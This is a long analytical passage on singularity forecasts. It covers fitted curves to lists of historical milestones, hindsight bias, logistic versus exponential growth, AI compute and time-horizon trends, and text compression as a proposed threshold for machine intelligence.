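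The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev worked out the date that the list implies. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted each gap into a rate of events per year, tried different end dates and kept the one that fitted best. He did the same for a list of 20 events by Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He also included the analysis, as *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, in *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures*, a volume that he and David LePoire edited in 2020. His results were:

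- Modis's list: y = 2.054/(2029 − t), with R² = 0.9989
- Panov's list: y = 1.886/(2027 − t), with R² = 0.9991

Korotayev had also let the exponent on the time remaining vary. He got values of 1.003 and 1.01 and rounded both to 1. The first equation implies that each gap between milestones is about 51 per cent as long as the previous one. It gives a rate of one milestone per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829.

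R² measures how much of the variation in the data a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. Values this high are easy to get here because the data cover so many powers of ten. For 27 events placed uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale of time, the same calculation would typically give about 0.97. Modis's list is more regular than that, perhaps because he merged events that happened close together. One entry covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Korotayev's fit shows that the rate of events in these lists rises faster than exponentially, but it can't show whether the events really crowd together or whether people choose them that way.

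The end date is also much less certain than R² suggests. If the first equation held exactly, adding 2.054 times any gap to the year in which it began would give 2029. The recent gaps in Modis's list give very different years:

| Gap begins | Gap ends | Length in years | End date it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy, Buddha (438 BC) | Zero, fall of Rome (560) | 997 | 1611 |
| Zero, fall of Rome (560) | Printing, Renaissance (1461) | 901 | 2411 |
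| Printing, Renaissance (1461) | Industrial revolution (1775) | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution (1775) | Modern physics, cars (1900) | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, cars (1900) | DNA, transistor (1950) | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor (1950) | Internet, genome (1995) | 45 | 2042 |

The date of 2029 is a compromise that depends mostly on the last few rows. Panov's date depends just as much on his choice of recent events. His last gap runs from the information revolution in 1950 to the Communist collapse in 1991, and on its own it implies 2027. If he had ended the gap with an event from 2001, it would imply 2046. Panov himself analysed the same list by a different method, in which each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and got 2004.

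### Always near

In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present, and he extended the line. According to Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the result was that inventions on the scale of agriculture or the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly took up Drum's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium. He argued that the chart would have looked the same at almost any time in history. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but anybody else would do.)

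The chart's horizontal axis is a logarithmic scale of years before the present, so the stretch from 1,000 to 100 years ago takes up as much room as the stretch from 100 to 10 years ago, or from 10 years ago to 1 year ago. The present is infinitely far along the axis. A straight line on such a chart therefore reaches a gap of zero between milestones exactly at the present, whatever year the chart is drawn. Kurzweil rejected Drum's extension of the line and told him by email that the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

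Korotayev avoids this problem by measuring time back from an end date that he fits to the data. If somebody in 1800 had applied the same ratio to the part of Modis's list that was then complete, the last three gaps would have given end dates of 1611, 2411 and 2106, and nothing would have singled out 1800. Kelly also wrongly thought that any exponential process makes a straight line on a log-log chart. An exponential curve bends on such a chart, and the line is straight only if the gaps between events are proportional to how long ago the events happened.

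But someone writing such a list in 1800 would have included more of the eighteenth century than Modis did and much less of the time before writing, since geologists had barely begun to discover how old the Earth is. This makes the choice of events a more serious problem than the choice of axes.

Kelly narrowed his claim in a 2026 exchange about the essay. A reader told him that the essay dealt with rates of change and did not rule out a sudden change in how society is organised. Kelly agreed and said such a change could come any day.

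### Who chooses the milestones

People know the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so they can name more events from it. They also haven't yet forgotten the recent events that will turn out not to matter. If the detail they remember thins out in proportion to distance, their lists will contain about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before. The gaps between events will then shrink by a constant ratio, and the events will converge near the time of writing, even if important events have always happened at the same rate.

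In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis recalls raising this possibility about his own list. He asked in a 2012 book chapter whether the crowding of milestones was "simply a matter of perception", and kept the passage despite the editor's vehement objections. An acquaintance had just told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, a claim few people would make now.

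The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had the same doubt about a list of his own. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he listed major events in human history that fall 2⁹, 2⁸, 2⁷ and so on human lifetimes before a convergence around 2040. Writing comes 64 lifetimes before that date and printing in China 16, give or take about 10 per cent. He suggested that people and history books may devote equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that are exponentially longer the further back they lie. He had already asked in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* whether the apparent convergence was only a by-product of this habit.

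Sagan's list, one of Modis's sources, shows how a compiler can create the pattern unintentionally. It comes from his "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, so that a day stands for about 40 million years and a second for nearly 500. From 570 million to 210 million years ago, his entries are all exactly 40 million years apart, one for each day. For the last 5,000 years, they are all 400 to 500 years apart, one for each second. The gaps shrink only from the first period to the second, because he switched from days to seconds.

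### Testing for hindsight

Comparing lists of milestones written in different periods would help to show whether the pattern is real or a product of hindsight. If milestones really do crowd toward a fixed date, lists from 1900 and 2000 should give the same date. If the pattern comes from how people remember the past, the later list should give a later date.

Henry Adams's law, from the early twentieth century, reaches its limit by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the astronomer Gerald Hawkins listed five "mindsteps", from the invention of images to modern technology, and his series ends in 2053. Both dates are many decades after the predictions were made, which counts against the simplest version of Kelly's objection. But the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko calculated in 2001 that the singularity had happened in 1981. There are too few of these lists, and their methods differ too much, to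 settle the question.

Korotayev relies on Modis and Panov having worked independently. He says he seriously doubted both lists, and had many complaints about their dates and choice of events, until he found that nearly the same equation fitted both. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's work, and they had no source in common. Of Panov's 30 sources, 18 were Russian works and 9 were translations into Russian. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten events and Panov has seven, and most of them don't match.

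This rules out copying, but not a habit the two men shared. They wrote within a few years of each other, and both knew the twentieth century much better than the Stone Age. Their disagreement about the events may even weaken Korotayev's case. If two people can choose largely different events and still get the same curve, the curve may come from how people sample the past.

A known mechanism would make the pattern more believable, and Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) propose one in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. They assume that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. A set of M things has 2^M possible combinations, so adding one thing doubles the number. Because larger combinations are less likely to work, the model multiplies the chance of success by a factor α, which is less than 1, for each member. The rate of new milestones is then proportional to (1 + α)^M,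 so every milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + α. They estimate α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's. In continuous time, the model produces the same kind of hyperbola that Korotayev found.

If time advances in steps, the model never reaches infinity, and Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity is a product of the continuous version. This is true but not very reassuring, because the number of milestones still becomes absurdly large within a few steps. More importantly, they consider a reliable estimate of the end date almost impossible, since it changes so much with the last observation. World population once followed a similar curve, and from the figures available at the time, Charlemagne would have expected a singularity in 300 years and Napoleon in 30. Dating errors arise easily, and their own data contain one, because they count Modis's dates back from 2020 although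 he counted from 2000. This moves the Internet and the genome from 1995 to 2015.

The same researchers also studied American patents, which are much less open to hindsight because the patent office records each one when it grants it. The number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, with no sign of a finite end date. This doesn't refute the milestone curve, because a patent is far smaller than a milestone like the invention of writing, but it does mean that a record made at the time shows no hyperbolic growth.

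### What the compilers expect

Most of the people who made or fitted these lists don't expect an explosion. Korotayev thinks the end date marks a turning point after which change slows down, and that the slowdown began some decades before it. His evidence is world population, which stopped following its own hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s. Grinchenko thinks change has been slowing since 1981, and Panov studied the slowing of science and technology soon after calculating his date of 2004. LePoire expects scarcer resources, costlier energy and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics to hold progress back. An exception is the historian Akop Nazaretyan, who wrote that the intervals between major transitions would vanish around the middle of this century. Korotayev replied that none of the calculations Nazaretyan cited supported this.

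Modis also expects a slowdown, because he fits an S-curve to his milestones. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) pointed out that if the acceleration continued, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, noted that the accelerating trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He had seen none, and his S-curve put the next one around 2033. By 2025 he had accepted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, years earlier than his S-curve had predicted one. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) puts the next milestone of similar importance around 2050.

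Korotayev's equations are harder to satisfy. By October 2026, the one for Modis's list requires a milestone about every thirteen months, and the one for Panov's list requires one about every six weeks. If we count forward from the Internet and the genome in 1995, the first equation puts milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026. A defender of the equation could match the first three dates to the breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition, GPT-3, and the first models trained to reason at length before answering. All three are advances in AI, which Modis counts as a single milestone, and somebody compiling a list in 2100 would probably do the same.

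## S-curves: a chain of them, or one large one

Kurzweil and Modis both use the logistic curve to describe how every technology eventually levels off. Kurzweil argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its ceiling, so overall progress remains exponential. Modis fits one logistic curve to technical change as a whole and concludes that its steepest part is near or already past. People now disagree about AI in the same way, fitting exponential and logistic curves to the same few years of data and getting very different forecasts.

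### A chain of curves

Kurzweil's main example is computing. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) lists five technologies that sustained the growth of computing power in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The calculators processed the 1890 American census, and a vacuum-tube computer at CBS predicted Eisenhower's election. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor parts would be only a few atoms wide.

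A chain of S-curves can add up to exponential growth, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a new technology takes over every ten years, and each can reach ten times the computing per dollar of the one before. The ceilings are then 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and computing per dollar doubles about every three years for as long as the chain lasts. If each technology adds only a fixed amount, the ceilings are 10, 20 and 30, and growth is linear. If each is still ten times better but takes twice as long to arrive as the last, the doubling time goes from 3 years to 6 and then to 12. Overall growth therefore depends on how large the steps are and how often they come, and the fact that each technology follows an S-curve doesn't determine either.

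Kurzweil expects more steps because he thinks technology draws mainly on the tools from earlier stages, which keep improving, and on human ingenuity and changing markets, which keep supplying new options. He is replying to the common objection that technology will run out of resources, as rabbits in Australia multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but does not expect computing to come near that limit this century. His argument explains why inventors might always have something new to try, but not why a replacement should be ready just when an old technology fades. Also, four handovers in computing are not many to generalise from.

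People can also disagree about what counts as a handover. Graphics processors (GPUs) are chips that do many calculations at once. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPUs made deep learning 5 to 15 times faster when researchers first switched to them, and more than 35 times faster by 2012. Someone could call GPUs the sixth technology or, since they are integrated circuits too, a late stage of the fifth.

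Prices give a clearer test of Kurzweil's double-exponential law, which implies that performance per dollar should by now double about every nine months. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Three years of data on one kind of chip cannot refute a law about a century of computing, but they show exponential growth without the acceleration he predicted.

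### One large curve

In 2002 Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to his thirteen sets of milestones. He preferred the logistic curve, partly for the quality of its fit and partly for common-sense reasons. He concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would, and estimated that its growth rate peaked in about 1990. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, an essay on the Singularity Weblog, discusses this estimate.

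Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeated the exercise with 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. He again calculated the complexity that each milestone adds from the gap before the next one, and then fitted the slope of a logistic curve, which is shaped like a bell:

f′(x) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

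Here x is a milestone's place in the list, not its date. M is the total complexity the whole curve adds, α is its steepness and x₀ is its midpoint. The best fit has M = 0.185, α = 0.81 and x₀ = 13.7. The midpoint falls between the Internet (number 13) and AI (number 14), at about 2015. Modis's estimate of the peak has moved some 25 years later in the 24 years since his first forecast, though the lists of milestones differ.

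The last four gaps between milestones in Modis's list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The fitted curve gives 27, 35 and 57 years for the next three gaps, which puts the next three milestones around 2050, 2085 and 2140. Modis expects the first of these to be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

The fit has an R² of 0.98, but the first nine points all lie below a tenth of the curve's peak, so the last few points almost entirely determine the fit. Modis placed the turning point, the curve's midpoint, at 13.7, beyond all 13 of his data points. The result also depends on the date he chose for AI. If he had used the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012, the last gap would be 17 years instead of 28. Each recent gap would then average 0.55 times the length of the one before, close to the 0.51 that Korotayev's equation gives for the longer list,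 and there would be little sign of a peak.

Modis (2007) recalled suggesting to Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of logistic forecasting, that anything that grows will fit a logistic curve. Marchetti agreed, saying, "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis took this as a provocation and insisted that a natural law needs more support than a good fit to the data.

Modis bases his argument partly on an analogy from physics. Cream resting on coffee and the uniform mixture at the end are both easy to describe, but the swirls in between are complicated. Complexity in the cup therefore rises and then falls as disorder increases, and Modis suggests that society's complexity will do the same. He adds that world population growth, which he considers a driver of innovation, peaked about 25 years before his complexity curve. The coffee analogy gives a reason to expect a peak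 but no way to date it. It may not apply to society, because the Earth, unlike the cup, keeps receiving energy from the sun.

*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that Modis's original data can be read as either the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity. This ambiguity is a general problem with logistic curves.

### Why early data cannot settle it

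An exponential curve and a logistic curve both start at 1 and at first double every year, but the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

The logistic curve reaches its midpoint just before year 10. For the first half of that time, it stays within about 3 per cent of a curve with no ceiling.

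The reason is that the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls in proportion to X/K, the share of the ceiling K that growth has already used up. In year 5, X is 3 per cent of the ceiling, so growth has slowed by only 3 per cent, and a forecaster has to infer the ceiling from that small slowdown. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* makes the same argument. ("Sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve.)

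At this stage, a measurement error of 10 per cent makes it impossible to tell whether growth has a ceiling or how high it is. In year 5 the reading is 29 with a ceiling of 300, and 32 with either a ceiling of 10,000 or no ceiling. Yet the midpoint comes in year 8 with a ceiling of 300, in year 13 with a ceiling of 10,000, and never without a ceiling. At the midpoint the growth rate has fallen by half, which is much easier to detect.

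*Sigmoids behaving badly* found the same problem in practice. S-curves often fit past data very well but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the midpoint to after it. Data from either the growth phase or the later phase alone contain little information about the other, including what slows the growth and how it began.

Forecasters can do better if they know the ceiling from another source. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, gives the example of the share of American adults who own a smartphone, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Nobody has a comparable figure for technology as a whole. The lack of one weakens Modis's forecast, but it doesn't help Kurzweil much, because a straight line on a logarithmic chart is equally poor evidence that no ceiling exists.

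### Scores that have to bend

AI researchers often measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored from 0 to 100 per cent. The ceiling is known, but it comes from the test rather than from the ability being measured. Suppose the odds that a system answers correctly start at 1 to 27 and triple every year. Its scores in successive years are 4, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 96 per cent. This is a logistic curve, and it flattens after the fourth year even though the odds keep improving at the same rate. Even if the ability improved faster and faster, the scores would still level off near 100 per cent.

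*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S-curve) and a straight line to the record scores on several benchmarks between 2020 and 2025. For each benchmark, it chose among the three using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The estimated ceiling was 94 per cent for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 92 per cent for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it was 104 per cent. Faulty questions could explain a ceiling below 100 per cent, but no score can exceed 100, so these estimates may mean little.

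A test also stops separating the best systems once they all score above 90 per cent. Researchers then write a harder test, on which scores start low and climb again. The resulting chart looks like Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, but researchers start each new curve by changing the test. The chart shows that AI systems have improved, but not whether they are improving exponentially.

When a scale ends at 100, a logistic curve is no evidence that the underlying ability is slowing down, a point that often gets lost in public arguments. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, posted about exponential improvements everywhere and conceded that "technically" he meant logistic ones. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* calls this a major concession, because logistic growth slows down and stops. That is mathematically correct, but the slowdown may come from the limit of the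 scale rather than the ability it measures.

### How long computing can keep growing

The computation developers use to train AI systems, usually called compute, has no such built-in maximum. OpenAI's widely quoted 2018 analysis, "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled about every two years. The analysis attributed most of the recent growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

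OpenAI expected that the trend could last several more years but that cost would eventually stop it. It thought the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Doubling every 3.4 months, cost would grow from $5 million to $1 trillion in about 18 doublings, or five years. Cheaper chips would have delayed this by about a year, so the trend could not have continued past the middle of the 2020s.

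In 2020 Thompson and colleagues warned that progress would become unaffordable even sooner. They collected 1,058 research papers and compared the systems' performance with the compute they used. In theory, compute has to grow at least as the fourth power of performance. For ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they estimated that the hardware needed for training grew roughly as the fourteenth power of performance. At that rate, cutting the error rate from 11.5 to 5 per cent, a factor of 2.3, takes about 100,000 times as much compute. They estimated the cost at about $100 billion on the hardware of the time, compared with about $1 million for the best existing system. A second formula fitted the data about equally well and gave a cost of $10 quintillion (10¹⁹ dollars). They concluded that deep learning would soon have to become far more efficient or give way to other methods.

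Growth in training compute slowed but remained very fast. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000 times. Companies paid for most of this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that their performance doubled every nine months, while their cost and power use doubled every year. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it used 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Its successor has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects a Meta data centre to reach the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028.

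Thompson and colleagues were right that further progress would require enormous amounts of money, but they underestimated how much companies would spend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $6 billion on compute in 2024, well above its revenue of $3.7 billion. Two years later, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Paying customers had made possible a budget that would have been absurd for a research project.

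The present trend has limits too. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these account for roughly all of the fivefold annual growth in compute. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving at that rate, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, doubling about every twenty months instead of every five. Better algorithms would reduce the effect on AI systems. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic progress were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

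Nobody knows when spending will level off, but extending the cost trend gives some idea. The largest machine cost $7 billion in March 2025. If that figure doubles every year, the largest machine will cost $100 billion around the start of 2029 and $1 trillion in 2032. Its power use would reach 100 gigawatts in 2033, enough for more than 80 million households. Builders might manage a $100 billion machine, but a machine that cost $1 trillion or used 100 gigawatts would require AI to take over a large part of the economy first.

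The supply of chips sets another limit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year while chip sales grew 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the available chips would double every year. A share of 1 per cent would reach 100 per cent within seven years. Growth in training compute must therefore slow unless chip production grows faster. The slower growth in chip sales since 2023 could be the start of a logistic curve, or just the end of an unusual surge after the release of ChatGPT.

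### S-curves fitted to AI's abilities

Measuring whether AI's abilities are levelling off requires a scale without a maximum score. METR, a research non-profit, uses a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also considered a logistic S-curve and found that the midpoint would be far in the future.

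Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's data and got the opposite result. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so by their account growth had already passed its fastest point. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

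This comparison favours their curve, as they acknowledge. METR fitted the logarithm of each horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally whether the horizon is seconds or hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizons themselves, compared the curves by that same error, and used a curve with one more parameter. The early systems hardly affect their fit, because even a large percentage error in a horizon of a few seconds is tiny in absolute terms. The midpoint therefore depends mostly on the last few systems, and a small change in their horizons could move it a long way.

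Later measurements contradicted the curve. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5 appeared two months after the supposed midpoint with a horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's revised scale, which implies a ceiling of around seven hours or less. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a system from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but even 16 hours is more than twice the implied ceiling. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with a seven-month doubling time would have predicted about half of that, so the exponential forecast was also too low.

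The time-horizon scale is uneven, which affects any curve fitted to it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems, up to Claude Mythos. They tested METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It holds fairly well for most lengths, but tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but steady progress could look like a sudden acceleration as systems pass through the 2-to-30-minute range, and like a slowdown as they leave it. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors had most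 of that range ahead of them.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which is closer to Kurzweil's chain. They treated a system's horizon as the product of its base ability, which comes mainly from larger models and more data, and a factor for reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly in 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, and they put the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. When two quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add, so the horizon grows fastest while both are rising and more slowly once one levels off. Growth stops when both have leveled off, unless another breakthrough of similar size starts a third curve.

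The second model explains how exponential growth could continue for years and then stop, but its forecast assumes that no third curve will appear. Kurzweil would expect one, and METR's data cannot show whether he is right. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and presented their own account as an alternative. They later published a version at a machine-learning conference as *Position*, with a subtitle stating that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The second model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until July 2026. METR added Claude Mythos, the last system in Nguyen and Fithian's data, two months before that, so those data cannot show which forecast is better.

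## Text compression as a threshold for general intelligence

None of these curves marks the point at which a machine becomes as intelligent as a person. In 1999 Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, proposed such a point, arguing that a program has artificial intelligence if it can compress ordinary English to 1.3 bits per character or less. Unlike a list of milestones with shrinking gaps, a threshold of this kind gives no date, but anyone can measure how close a program is to it. The idea returned in 2020, when GPT-3 predicted text so well that several people tried to work out how far it was from human level. Converting the units shows that GPT-3 had already reached most of the thresholds they had in mind.

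### Why predicting text is the same as compressing it

A compression program shortens a text by giving likely characters short codes and unlikely ones long codes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the ideal code for a character with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. A character with probability 1/2 needs one bit, and one with probability 1/8 needs three. A character that is certain needs no bits, because the program that restores the text can fill it in.

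Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of the unfinished phrase "roses are r", where we can suppose the next character is e. A program with no information about English gives the 26 letters and the space the same probability, 1/27, and needs 4.75 bits to encode the e. A program that predicts a vowel after an r, with each of the five equally likely, needs 2.3 bits. A program that uses the fact that roses are red to give the e a probability of 95 per cent needs only 0.07 bits. Confident mistakes add many bits, since a program that gave the e one chance in a thousand would need 10. The program's score is the average number of bits it needs per character over a long text.

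Real programs come very close to these ideal lengths with a method called arithmetic coding. Suppose a language has three characters, A with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each. The encoder divides the numbers from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so A gets 0 to 1/2, B gets 1/2 to 3/4, and C gets the rest. To encode AB, it divides A's range in the same way, which gives B the numbers from 1/4 to 3/8. All of these begin with 0.010 in binary, so the three bits 010 are enough to identify the message. This matches the ideal length, because AB has a probability of 1/8 and −log₂(1/8) is 3. The decoder makes the same predictions, repeats the divisions and recovers AB.

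The decoder needs an exact copy of the predictor. According to Mahoney, people can't compress text well, even though they are good at predicting it, because nobody can copy a brain.

No predictor can compress text into fewer bits, on average, than one that knows the true probabilities. That minimum average is the entropy of the language. Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, so the first estimates of its entropy came from experiments on people.

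### How well people predict

In Shannon's 1951 experiment, people guessed each character of a passage until they got it right, then moved on to the next. They could consult dictionaries and tables of letter frequencies. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The range is wide because a guess shows only which character a person thinks most likely. Someone who guesses e first may think it 30 per cent likely or 99 per cent likely. If e is correct, it carries 1.7 bits of information in the first case and almost none in the second.

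In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King removed this ambiguity by having people bet on the next character. In such a game, a player divides all her money among the 27 characters, and the bank pays 27 times the stake on the right one. If she puts 40 per cent on the right character, her money grows 10.8-fold, so researchers can calculate from her winnings the probability she gave it. Cover and King found an upper limit of 1.3 bits per character, which corresponds to a typical stake of about 40 per cent.

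Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, considered even this too high, because people overestimate the probability of unlikely events. He simulated Shannon's game with computer models whose probabilities he knew, and concluded that the entropy of English was about 1 bit per character. The experiments had used text without capitals or punctuation, which he estimated would add another quarter of a bit per character. The human baseline was therefore uncertain by a factor of two before anyone compared it with a modern language model.

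### From a threshold to a prize

In 1999 Mahoney wrote that a score of 1.3 bits or less "indicates that the machine has AI". He proposed the test as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Anyone can repeat a compression test and get the same number, unlike a Turing test, whose result depends on the judge.

His main argument was that perfect compression is harder than passing the Turing test. Suppose a machine can calculate the probability P that people would produce any given string of text. When the judge asks question q, the machine can give each answer a with probability P(qa)/P(q), which is how often people asked q reply with a. Its answers then have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge can only guess which is which. A machine can also pass with less information, because one that always gives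 the most common answer may seem more human than the real person, who sometimes says something odd.

The argument is sound for a machine whose probabilities are exactly right, but that machine's score would equal the entropy of English, and 1.3 bits is only an upper limit on that entropy. If the true figure is 1 bit, a machine that scores 1.3 wastes nearly a quarter of its bits. It may waste them on the questions that would show a judge it is a machine, so the argument doesn't justify setting the threshold at 1.3.

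Mahoney also argued that people use every kind of knowledge to predict text, from spelling to facts about roses, and that compression, like AI, was still unsolved. The best program he tested on two novels and a technical book needed 1.87 bits per character. In another test, he swapped pairs of letters, words or phrases in a Thomas Hardy novel and compressed the result. The better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning, which supports his view that compression and understanding are related but doesn't show that they become the same thing at a particular score.

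The AI researcher Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a contest in 2006. He had proved that an ideal agent in an unknown environment would act on the shortest program that explains everything it has observed. No computer can find that program in general, but the result gave him a theoretical reason to treat compression as a measure of intelligence. The Hutter Prize rewards anyone who sets a new record for compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia. In 2020 Hutter enlarged the file from 100 megabytes to a gigabyte and raised the prize fund tenfold to a nominal €500,000. An entrant who beats the record by 3 per cent wins 3 per cent of the fund.

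The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* says that a gigabyte of text holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult. It claims that if a program compressed the file better than a human could, most people would agree that it was artificial general intelligence. It puts the human level at 75 megabytes, using Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits per character for a billion characters. Shannon's upper figure, which Mahoney used, would give about 162 megabytes.

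The FAQ lists a record of about 116 megabytes, or 0.93 bits per character. A program that runs on a single processor core with less than 10 gigabytes of memory has therefore easily beaten Mahoney's threshold, and nobody considers it intelligent. The comparison is rough because a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup, some of it easy to predict. Still, the capitals and punctuation in the rest make it harder to predict than the text in Shannon's experiment.

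The prize counts the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed file, since an entrant could otherwise hide the whole text in the decompressor. This rule also excludes large language models, because GPT-3 takes up at least 500 gigabytes, hundreds of times more than the file. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that if an extra terabyte of model saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text, it reduces the total size only when there are more than 800 terabytes of text. A program can avoid storing a trained model by starting untrained and learning from the file as it compresses it, but large networks are too slow to do this within the contest's limits. The essay concludes that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, and that the important progress on text prediction happened elsewhere.

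### Scaling laws and the last fraction of a bit

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported how prediction improves as language models grow. The models it tested ranged from 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to 1.5 billion. They predicted tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of single characters. The researchers measured loss, the average number of nats needed to encode a token. A nat is a unit like the bit but based on natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.

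They found that loss L falls as a power of the compute C used for training:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

With C measured in petaflop/s-days (a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Related laws held for the number of parameters and the amount of text. The trends were smooth and showed no sign of bending, so developers could predict the loss of a much larger model before they paid to train it.

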